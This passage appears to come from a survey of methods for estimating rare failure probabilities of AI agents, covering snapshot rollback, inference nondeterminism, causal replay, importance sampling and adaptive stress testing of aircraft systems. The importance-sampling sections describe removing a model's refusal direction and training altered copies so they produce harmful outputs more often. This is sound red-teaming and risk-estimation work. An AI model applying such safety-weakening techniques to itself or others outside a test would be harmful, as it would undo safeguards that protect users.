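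One remedy is a compensating action, a second operation that reverses the first. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records how to undo each change an agent makes to a remote database. The system saves the old values of the affected rows before each change and notes which rows are new afterwards. To go back, it undoes the changes in reverse order and then restores the local files and programs. On 50 database tasks, the system added 3 percent to the completion time. On two sets of tasks without a remote database, it added 1 percent and just under 3 percent, compared with 20 and 59 percent for saving the whole state each time.

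Planarian's purpose is to let agents and users recover from mistakes, and a tester who wants to estimate a failure probability would have to change how it works in several respects:

- It doesn't rewind the agent's context. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, which helps it do better next time but also changes its probabilities. A tester has to restore the old context as well.
- It refuses requests that it cannot undo. An agent whose command fails for this reason may behave differently from one in ordinary use.
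- It can't give each copy its own version of a remote database unless the service supports this, as Neon and Dolt do. Otherwise it bars the copies from using the database.

Compensation also restores the data without undoing the effects the agent's change has already had. If the agent deletes a customer's record and Planarian restores it a minute later, an employee may already have told the customer that they have no account. Planarian's guarantee applies only if nobody else is changing the data the agent uses.

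A tester can avoid these problems by running a simulated service, such as a fake bank or mail server, inside the sandbox, so that the snapshot includes it and every copy gets its own. But the results then depend on how closely the fake resembles the real service. Differences between the simulated and real environments were the main cause of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

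Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, traced the variation mainly to how busy the server is.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 gives 10^20, because rounding removes the 0.1, and subtracting 10^20 then gives 0. But subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

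According to the post, a language model's output can vary because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests are arriving. To keep the chip busy, the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. The additions then happen in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token scores highest. The post rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order. When a model generates text, the same chip with the same batch of inputs gives exactly the same result every time.

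To measure the effect, the researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

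### What identical outputs cost

This remedy, batch-invariant computation, slows the model down. In the post's own speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Newer methods have reduced the cost considerably:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. It recommends this mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.
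- Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24 to 36 percent when it applied to every request. When only one request in a batch of eleven needed it, the whole batch still slowed by 56 percent. LLM-42 lost less than 3 percent in that case. It writes tokens in the usual fast way, recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, and discards everything after the first mismatch.
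- *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of the computation fixed and achieves 15 to 324 percent higher throughput than batch-invariant methods.
- *BlockLock* (2026), from November, also fixes the shape of the batch. It adds 5.4 to 6.9 percent to the response time of vLLM, another popular program, whose own batch-invariant mode more than doubles it.

Fixing the effect of batch size may not be enough for a tester who restarts from saved prefixes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared a model's raw next-token scores when the server read a prompt from scratch with those when it reused cached results. With Llama 3.1 8B, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang nearly always gave identical scores. With Gemma 3 4B, only 9 to 13 of 14 comparisons matched, depending on the settings. A tiny difference in scores usually doesn't change the chosen token, but over thousands of tokens such differences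 may change one. The researchers also built a system, Vosti, and partly verified it with computer-checked proofs. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic one.

Splitting doesn't require a deterministic server. The copies are supposed to differ, and at ordinary temperatures rounding shifts the probabilities only slightly. At temperature 0, a deterministic server can even be a problem, because every copy would repeat the same continuation unless its environment responded differently. On an ordinary server at temperature 0, the copies differ partly because of other users' traffic, so a failure rate measured on a quiet server may not hold on a busy one.

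SGLang also accepts a separate random seed for each request, which makes its deterministic mode repeatable above temperature 0. A tester can give each copy its own seed, so that the copies differ but any copy that fails can be regenerated. If the environment is repeatable too, the tester can draw the random samples that splitting needs and confirm a witness by replaying it exactly.

### How soon repeated runs diverge

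Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same software-repair task and recorded the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median was token 5 at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median was token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at 0. The first difference typically came within the first 1 percent of the run, so lowering the temperature delayed it only slightly relative to the run's length.

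A tester can't count on returning to an interesting state by rerunning the agent with the same request, even at temperature 0. The tester has to restore the state from a snapshot or recreate it by replaying recorded outputs.

Overall scores also varied, with the best and worst of ten benchmark runs differing by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points for each combination of model, harness and temperature. Results on individual tasks varied more. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. The researchers calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

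Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in scores, and it sometimes changed the agent's ability. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 percent in the other harness at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 percent at 0. A larger model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its settings. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to make runs repeatable may be measuring a different agent from the one people use.

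### Finding the step that caused a failure

Fresh sampling can also show where a run went wrong. The step that does the damage often differs from the step that made it likely, and language models reading a transcript are poor at telling the two apart. On one benchmark, the best model identified the right step in only about 14 percent of cases. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead reruns the agent from each step and measures how the outcome changes.

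The method keeps all actions before a chosen step as they were, has the same model choose that step's action again, and lets the run continue to the end. Repeating this many times gives the probability of failure from that point. For example, suppose the database agent connected to the live database at step 10, wrongly noted at step 11 that it was the test copy, and deleted the records at step 14. The results might be:

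| Step at which the model chooses again | Runs that still fail |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 11 | 30% |
| 12 | 97% |
| 14 | 99% |

Choosing again at step 10 prevents most failures, but step 10 isn't necessarily the cause, because every later step changes too, including the mistaken note. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step at which choosing again still makes a statistically significant difference. In this example, that would be step 11, if the small differences after it are within the margin of error. The percentages in the table are also estimates of the ideal progress score for splitting.

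Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong in 30 percent of fresh attempts. If the model chooses again at both steps, the failure probability drops from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. If it chooses again at only one step and the other stays wrong, the probability drops to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two single-step effects add up to 1.4, more than the total effect of 0.91.

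Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could change. A step has an effect of 0.7 if it changes first and 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 0.455. In a synthetic test with this structure, the method's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

Before relying on such results, a tester needs to know how faithfully the run can be restarted. Causal Agent Replay reports an action-match rate, which is how often the model takes the recorded action when given the recorded state. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed took the recorded action every time. Shah gives no rate for a hosted model.

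The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the context or switch to another model partway through. Researchers could use it to run Lee's proposed experiment, steering one copy of a drifting run back on course and leaving the other alone. So far, Shah has validated the method only on synthetic cases and demonstrated it with simulated tools. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations from each step of a 50-step run require 5,000 partial runs.

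### What an outside tester cannot restore

A tester who reaches a model only through a company's hosted interface can save the messages, the tool results and any environment on their own machines. That is often enough to continue a run many times, but the tester may be unable to restore or control:

- reasoning that the company doesn't reveal or accept back;
- memory, files and processes on the company's servers;
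- the random seed, the batch size and the cached computation;
- the exact model version, if the company has updated it;
- the temperature, which Shah notes some leading models no longer let users set.

Without the seed and batch size, the tester can't regenerate the run exactly but can still use splitting. Missing reasoning or memory is more serious because it can change the probabilities of the agent's next actions. If the interface also doesn't return token probabilities, the tester can't calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular witness.

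The tester can check for such changes in common behaviour. They could take 2,000 ordinary runs, let half continue undisturbed past step 20, and rebuild the other half at that step from the saved messages and environment. They would then compare how often the agent in each group checks the database's address before its next command. If it normally does so about half the time, a gap of more than 4.4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance and would suggest that the snapshot is missing something that affects the agent's behaviour. A smaller gap would be reassuring about that behaviour, but missing information could still affect a rare failure.

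## Can sampling be shifted towards failures without losing the true probability?

Suppose a tester alters the database agent so that it deletes live data in one run in ten instead of one in a million. A thousand runs then produce about 100 failures. The altered agent is 100,000 times more likely to fail, so the tester counts each failure as 0.00001 of a failure. The 100 failures add up to 0.001, and dividing by the thousand runs gives the original failure rate of one in a million.

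This is importance sampling. Unlike splitting, it changes the model's probabilities, but the tester doesn't need snapshots because every run can start from the beginning.

### The weight of a whole run

Let p(y) be the probability that the original agent produces trajectory y, and q(y) the probability that the altered agent does. Statisticians call q the proposal. The failure probability is the sum of p(y) over all failing trajectories, which we can rewrite as

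P(failure) = sum over failing y of q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)]

To estimate the original agent's failure probability, the tester adds up the importance weights, p(y) / q(y), of the altered agent's failing runs and divides by its total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average if the altered agent can produce every failing trajectory that the original can.

If the user and the environment respond to both agents in the same way, their factors in p(y) and q(y) cancel, and the weight is a product of one ratio per token that the model writes:

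w = p(token 1) / q(token 1) × p(token 2 | earlier text) / q(token 2 | earlier text) × …

If the alteration raises the chance of connecting to the live database from 0.001 to 0.5 and the chance of then deleting records from 0.001 to 0.2, and changes nothing else, the weight is 0.002 × 0.005 = 0.00001.

### Why length hurts

In practice, altering a model shifts the probability of nearly every token a little. The average weight over all runs is still 1, but the weights spread out as the ratios multiply. The usual measure of this spread is the second moment, the average squared weight. N weighted runs have an effective sample size of roughly N divided by the second moment.

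Raising the probability of one side of an even choice from 50 to 55 percent multiplies the second moment of the importance weights by about 1.01. If every step does this, a thousand steps multiply it by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and a million runs have an effective sample size of about 48.

With a thousand such choices, half of all runs have a weight below about 0.007, and a few runs with very large weights bring the average up to 1. A sample that misses those runs gives an estimate that is much too low.

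Only failing runs contribute to the estimate of a failure probability, so only their weights need to be similar. Altering fewer steps helps. With ten altered steps instead of a thousand, the second moment grows by only 10 percent.

### Two ways a proposal can fail

Yang and colleagues separate the two problems in a formula for the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability:

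relative variance = [(1 − r) + D] / (r × N)

Here r is the share of altered runs that fail, and D measures how unevenly the weights are distributed among failing runs. If r is 10 percent and all failing runs have the same weight, so that D is 0, 900 runs give a relative error of 10 percent, however rare the failure is in unaltered runs. If r is 0.1 percent and D is still 0, the same precision takes 99,900 runs. If r is 10 percent but D is 9, it takes 9,900 runs.

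D becomes large when the alteration makes some kinds of failure common but leaves others rare. The database agent from earlier, for example, can delete data through a direct connection or a clean-up script, each with a probability of one in a million. Suppose the altered agent deletes data through the direct connection in half of its runs and through the script as rarely as before. A thousand runs then contain about 500 failures, all with a weight of about 0.000002, so the estimate is one in a million, half the true value.

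The 500 weights are almost identical, so D appears to be zero. Its true value is about 125,000, because a run that uses the script would have a weight of about 1. Only one test in a thousand contains such a run, so the tester can't detect the missing half from the weights.

An ideal proposal would produce only failing runs, in the same relative proportions as the original agent does, and its estimate would have no variance. But constructing it exactly would require already knowing the failure probability.

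### Training a model to fail in the right proportions

Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, makes the proposal by training a copy of the model. Training changes the copy's parameters, which are usually called weights but have nothing to do with importance weights. In the main experiments, the method repeats these steps 300 times:

1. The altered model writes 128 responses.
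2. A training signal, calculated from the model's token probabilities, measures how strongly the model leans towards the failure.
3. A penalty measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's at each position.
4. The software changes the parameters to increase the signal minus the penalty.
5. It strengthens the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relaxes it otherwise.

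The altered model then writes a fresh set of responses for the estimate.

The signal doesn't have to match the failure exactly, and training can start before anyone has seen a failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. This also encourages attempts to delete without the needed permissions, which are harmless but waste samples. A signal that ignores one kind of failure is a bigger problem, because the penalty cannot bring that kind back into the samples.

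The penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q / p) over the altered model's own responses. It is used instead of D because a batch of responses usually misses the runs that make D large. The divergence rises when the model concentrates on a few outputs, and those outputs do appear in the batch. The software monitors the weights of all responses until at least a tenth of the batch fails, then monitors only the weights of failing responses.

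The tests used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The easiest events to verify were those in which a particular token appeared in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. To get reliable reference values, the researchers sampled about a million ordinary responses and added up the target token's probability at each position until it first appeared. Even responses that never contain the token contribute to this calculation. It is already an efficient estimator, so Iterative Unalignment is needed for these events only to check that it works.

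For token events rarer than one in ten million, the average speedup over naive Monte Carlo was more than 800-fold, including training time. For 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, getting 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value took about 37 minutes on one graphics chip, compared with about 25 days for naive Monte Carlo. Even at this accuracy, the estimate for a one-in-ten-million failure could be one in 100 million.

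The gains were smaller when an event required three tokens. For the rarest such events, with probabilities of a few in a million or less, computing time fell 35-fold if the tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold if any order counted. In six of the ten three-token tests, training took more computing time than it saved, mostly because the events were common enough to find by ordinary sampling. The smaller gains matter for agents because the failures that long runs make more likely are those that need several events in sequence.

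### Steering activations instead of training

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) change the model's activations while it writes, without changing its parameters. They compare its average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations makes harmful answers more common.

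To limit the spread of the weights, they blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and can switch to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. From then on, every ratio is 1, so the rest of the response adds nothing to the spread. They tune the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests.

They tested five models on 313 harmful requests and report estimates similar to those of naive Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary responses per request. A harmful response with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average in that many samples, so the comparison provides little evidence about rarer failures. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion, too low for the reference samples to confirm. An ordinary paraphrase of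 the same request raised the estimate to 1.5 in a thousand. Even a precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when other users word the same question differently.

*PosteriorBench* separately compares steering and several training methods. The researchers labelled a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B and selected 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. No method both needed few model calls and closely reproduced the original mix of failing responses. Steering and prompting improved little beyond about 100,000 calls. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour matched them after about a million calls, most of which were used to find the examples. The comparison did not include Iterative Unalignment.

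### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Earlier work by Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from a model's activations. A newer method, logit path extrapolation, extrapolates from a second version of the model that has had less safety training or has lost some of its effect. At each token, it mixes the two models' raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits:

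mixed score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score

The tester measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1, the original model. If the rate is 10 percent at α = 0.4, 1 percent at 0.6 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, the forecast for the original model is 0.01 percent.

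The main test used Qwen 3 4B and a modified version with its refusal direction removed. The task was to pick out, from harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as naive Monte Carlo while using up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its probabilities are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling from the modified version, but that importance sampling didn't include the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use.

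The method doesn't use importance weights, so it avoids the problem of weights spreading out over long runs. But the line may not stay straight. If the less safe database agent deletes data only through a direct connection, while the original mostly does so through the clean-up script, the line can miss most of the original's risk.

### Correcting the weights during the run

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo combines altered sampling probabilities with the copying used in splitting. A judge can recognise many failures only once the response is complete. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues therefore train twist functions, which estimate from a partial response how it is likely to end (*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2024). A perfect twist function for a failure would be the ideal progress score for splitting.

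*Foresight* (2026), which applies the method to physical systems, sets out an estimator that divides a run into blocks. Adapted to a model's text, with g for the twist function, the weight of one block is

u = [p(block) / q(block)] × [g(end of block) / g(start of block)]

To estimate the failure probability, the algorithm averages u in each block and multiplies the averages together. At the start of the run g is 1, and at the end it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. After each block, the algorithm copies runs in proportion to their weights and resets the weights, so no run's weight builds up into a product of a thousand ratios. A poor twist function leaves the estimate correct on average but can make it very imprecise.

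So far the results for rare text are weak. Yang and colleagues tried a variant that looked two tokens ahead instead of learning a twist function. On ten token events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, it was 0.87 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, because the copies concentrated on a few prefixes. In *PosteriorBench*, learned twist functions did no better than fine-tuning on real examples.

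Learning from yes/no labels also requires examples of the failure, which a tester may not have. Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a method from August 2026, is meant to avoid this requirement by training towards progressively higher scores from a classifier. *PosteriorBench* excluded it because it needs graded scores and the benchmark supplies only yes/no labels.

A trained proposal can also become tied to one definition of failure. In the story experiment by Liu and colleagues, only twisted sequential Monte Carlo and activation steering gave low estimates after the toxicity threshold changed. Each had used 10,240 samples for training.

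### Changing one response again and again

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chain sampling, which moves from one complete response to another. The algorithm cuts the current response at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. It keeps the new response if the score is higher. If the score is lower, it keeps the new response with a probability that shrinks as the drop grows, and otherwise returns to the old one. The chain therefore spends more time on high-scoring responses. The researchers run chains that favour high scores to different degrees and combine the results to recover the original probabilities.

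They tested this on a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, looking for 100-token continuations that were unusually hard to read or had extreme probabilities. With about 400 million tokens for each method, Markov chain sampling reached much rarer scores than ordinary sampling. The hardest texts to read were often long repetitions of one syllable, to which the model gave a high probability. They had no independent reference values for the rarest scores, and some estimates there still changed by about 100% when they doubled the chain length.

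Yang and colleagues ran the method on five token events, allowing it 1.38 times as much computation as an Iterative Unalignment estimate. It estimated the two most common events well, at six in 10,000 and one in 100,000, but found no examples of the other three, which had probabilities of 1.8 in a million or less. Iterative Unalignment's estimates were within 36 percent of the reference values for all five. Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment and did not tune the other method's chains for each event, but their comparison shows that chains can miss a failure completely and still pass a standard convergence check.

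| Method | Access needed | Size of models tested | Rarest events checked | Best verified gain over naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Unalignment | Parameters | 120 million and 2.6 billion | About 1 in a billion | Over 800-fold on average for the rarest token events |
| Activation steering | Activations and token probabilities | 1 to 14 billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 10- to 20-fold |
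| Logit path extrapolation | Logits of the model and a less safe version | 4 billion | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30-fold, for ranking requests |
| Learned twist functions | Token probabilities | 0.8 billion in *PosteriorBench* | About 1 in 100,000 | None over fine-tuning on examples |
| Markov chain sampling | Responses, and a way to continue partial ones | 8 million and 120 million | About 1 in 100,000 | More precise for rare scores, with no single figure |

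### From short responses to agents

None of these experiments gave the model tools or an environment, but the mathematics extends to agents. Angell and colleagues write out the weight for a conversation with a simulated user, though they have not tested it. Only the model's own tokens contribute ratios, so a long file that the agent reads adds nothing to the spread of the weights. Hidden reasoning does add to the spread, because the model writes it, even if the judge looks only at the agent's actions.

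Length is the main obstacle. If each token multiplies the second moment by 1.001, then 10,000 tokens multiply it by about 22,000. On GPT-2 Small, the gain in computing time from Iterative Unalignment fell from about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens to 949-fold at 50. The decline is modest, but an agent run of 10,000 tokens is 200 times as long as the longest response tested.

Changing the probability of a single decision can work much better. Suppose the database agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of connecting to the live database at each of 200 steps. A tester raises this chance to one in 100 and switches back to the original agent once a connection is made. About 87 percent of runs now connect, compared with 0.2 percent before, and the weights of those runs range only from 0.001 to 0.0074. Estimating the chance of a connection with a 10 percent error takes about 60 runs instead of 50,000.

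This example assumes that the tester knows the connection matters and can control its probability. A real agent can connect through many commands, each several tokens long, and changing the probability of one command may leave the others as rare as before. The altered agent is also meant to cause damage often, so the tester has to run it in a sandbox.

Outside testers often can't calculate importance weights because the company's interface doesn't return token probabilities. Markov chain sampling avoids this problem, but it cuts an agent's run at a random step and continues from there, which requires a snapshot of the environment. Varying the prompts, as Eshra and colleagues do, needs only the model's responses, but it measures the risk across prompts rather than the chance that a run on one task happens to fail.

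Before relying on an estimate for a rare failure, a tester can use the same altered agent to estimate the probability of a more common event that can lead to it, such as connecting to the live database, and compare that estimate with the event's frequency in ordinary runs. A clear disagreement would show that something is wrong with the weights or the proposal. Agreement would support the estimate for that event, but the altered agent could still be missing a route to the failure that doesn't involve a connection. Any failing run it produces still shows that the failure can happen, provided that the original agent could have taken the same actions.

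## How are failures searched for in aircraft, cars and other autonomous systems?

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems almost never fail in ordinary flight, so testers put them in a simulator and control all the outside influences on them, called disturbances, such as the wind, sensor errors and the pilots' manoeuvres. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any disturbances that make the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely of these, and estimating the total probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings such methods into a common framework.

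Splitting and importance sampling serve the third aim. The first two need only a witness and no weights.

### The most likely path to a failure

An oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, and no software could prevent the crash. A search for any failure at all may keep returning such cases. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. If x(t) is the disturbance at step t and s(t) the state of the simulation, adaptive stress testing (AST) tries to

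maximise p(x(1) | s(1)) × p(x(2) | s(2)) × … × p(x(T) | s(T)), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Suppose a drone hovers 3 metres from a wall for four seconds. In each second the air is calm with probability 0.9, a light gust pushes the drone 1 metre towards the wall with probability 0.0999, or a violent gust pushes it 3 metres with probability 0.0001. The drone is too slow to recover between gusts. The most extreme path to a collision is a violent gust in the first second, with a probability of 0.0001. Three light gusts in a row also cause a collision, with a probability of 0.0999³, or about 0.001. Adaptive stress testing (AST) should return the path with three light gusts, which is about ten times as likely and more useful to engineers studying the drone's weakness.

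The search learns from a reward with three parts:

- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability;
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run that doesn't fail, minus the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total among failing runs. The bonus must be large enough to make collisions score higher than calm runs. Without a bonus, the three light gusts score −6.9 and the violent gust −9.2, but four calm seconds score −3.4 (−0.4 for the probabilities and −3 for the distance), so the search would learn to produce no gusts. With a bonus of 100, the two collisions score 93.1 and 90.8.

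The miss distance shows how close a safe run came to failure. This is most useful before the search has found any failure, because without it all safe runs would score the same.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) does not need access to the internals of the system being tested. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) lists the only three functions it needs from the simulator: Initialize, Step and IsTerminal. Initialize resets the simulation. Step applies one disturbance and returns its probability and whether the system has failed. IsTerminal returns whether the run is over.

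### Tree search, replayed seeds and neural networks

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. Each iteration starts at the beginning of a run and follows the tree. At every point it has visited before, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average reward from that point onward after choosing this disturbance, N is the number of times the search has visited the point, and n is the number of times it has chosen this disturbance there. The second term favours disturbances the search has rarely tried, and c sets the weight of that term. When the search reaches a new point, it adds the point to the tree and finishes the run with random disturbances. It then updates Q along the path.

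If the possible disturbances are practically unlimited, the search could try a new one every time and never return to a promising one. Lee and colleagues therefore let the search add a new disturbance at a point only while it has tried fewer than k × N^α there, where N is the number of times it has visited that point. With their settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the search will have tried about 25 disturbances at a point it has visited 100 times.

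The collision-avoidance software under test was a compiled program that didn't expose its internal state, so testers couldn't save a snapshot and continue from it. Instead, the search chooses the seed for the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so a list of seeds identifies a state, and replaying the list from the start leads back to it. The list also lets engineers reproduce any failure the search finds. Replaying a simulated flight of 50 steps takes little compute, but replaying takes much more if a language model has to generate every step again.

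The alternative to a tree is a neural network that learns which disturbance to apply next. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) trained one to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The network controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It received a larger penalty at each step for more unusual disturbances, and a run that ended without a collision brought a further penalty that grew with the pedestrian's final distance from the car.

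An earlier version needed the simulator's state and a separate network for every starting situation. Five numbers describe the start, including the car's position and speed, so covering ten values of each would require 100,000 networks. The new network uses an internal memory instead of the simulator's state and takes the starting situation as an input. One network can therefore search from any start within a range that puts the car about 26 to 44 metres from the crosswalk, travelling at 8 to 14 metres per second.

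### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

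The 100 starting situations for two aircraft came from a statistical model of radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew, but they always obeyed the system's vertical instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones. With 2,000 iterations per situation, the search found a near-collision in 18 of the 100. In 100 situations with three aircraft, it found 25 near-collisions with 1,000 iterations per situation.

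The researchers also ran the tree search and naive Monte Carlo on a laptop for the same amount of computing time. The tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, and Monte Carlo found none.

The 18 percent is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000 across nearly six million encounters from the same kind of model. At that rate, 200,000 ordinary simulations of new encounters, the same number of simulations as the tree search used, would produce about 35 near-collisions. This comparison is rough because the versions, and perhaps the simulations, differed, but it suggests that Monte Carlo did badly partly because it reused 100 starting situations instead of drawing new ones.

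Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction to climb but before the pilot reacted, so the climb started from below the other aircraft. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the instruction during the reaction delay, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass.

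The three-aircraft tests exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. The systems work in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while the others fly around it. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages and get the same instruction, so they close in without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

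### Failures in one version and not the other

A new version of a system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The reward went up if ACAS X failed and down if TCAS did, and it again favoured likely paths.

The search ran 3,000 iterations from each of 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths per situation. Among these 27,000 paths were 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search found 39 that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The ten paths from one situation can be nearly the same, so counting situations gives a better comparison. There were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 percent of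 the time. The result agrees with much larger Monte Carlo studies in which ACAS X reduced the risk by 17 to 54 percent.

The individual cases were more informative than the totals. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before alerting pilots, which avoids unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes issued instructions for aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed them. A developer could compare two versions of an AI agent in the same way, but their runs can't be compared step by step once the agents take different actions.

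### Thousands of failures, few kinds

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. A failure was a turn whose stated length didn't match its angle and radius. This software takes the whole flight plan at once, so the search built each plan waypoint by waypoint and ran the software only at the end. Each method had 5,000 runs:

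| Method | Failures | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts its sampling distribution to resemble its best results so far. Moss and colleagues report that the failures AST found were about ten times more likely than those found by naive Monte Carlo, while those found by the cross-entropy method were extremely unlikely.

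The count of 4,394 exaggerates AST's advantage. After about 500 runs, AST mostly searched for more likely variations of failures it had already found, so many of the failures differ only slightly. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row. An engineer who needs one example to start debugging would have had it after 61 runs with AST and 128 with Monte Carlo. Each method was tested in only one experiment, so even that difference could be luck. AST also found failures that no other method found, in which two waypoints were close together but not identical.

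### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification tools usually get their progress score from the requirement itself. The tester writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Corso and colleagues give the rule for two aircraft as

always not (horizontal distance < 500 and vertical distance < 100)

A run either meets this rule or breaks it, but a number called robustness also measures by how much. The aircraft are safe at a given moment if either distance is large enough, so the margin at that moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). "Always" means that the worst moment counts, so the robustness of the run is the smallest of these margins:

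| Time | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2,000 ft | 40 ft | 1,500 |
| 20 s | 700 ft | 130 ft | 200 |
| 30 s | 450 ft | 160 ft | 60 |
| 40 s | 900 ft | 90 ft | 400 |

This run has a robustness of 60, so it meets the requirement with 60 feet to spare. If the vertical distance at 30 seconds were 70 feet, the margin there would be −30 and the run would violate the requirement. For a requirement that uses "eventually", robustness is the margin at the best moment instead of the worst.

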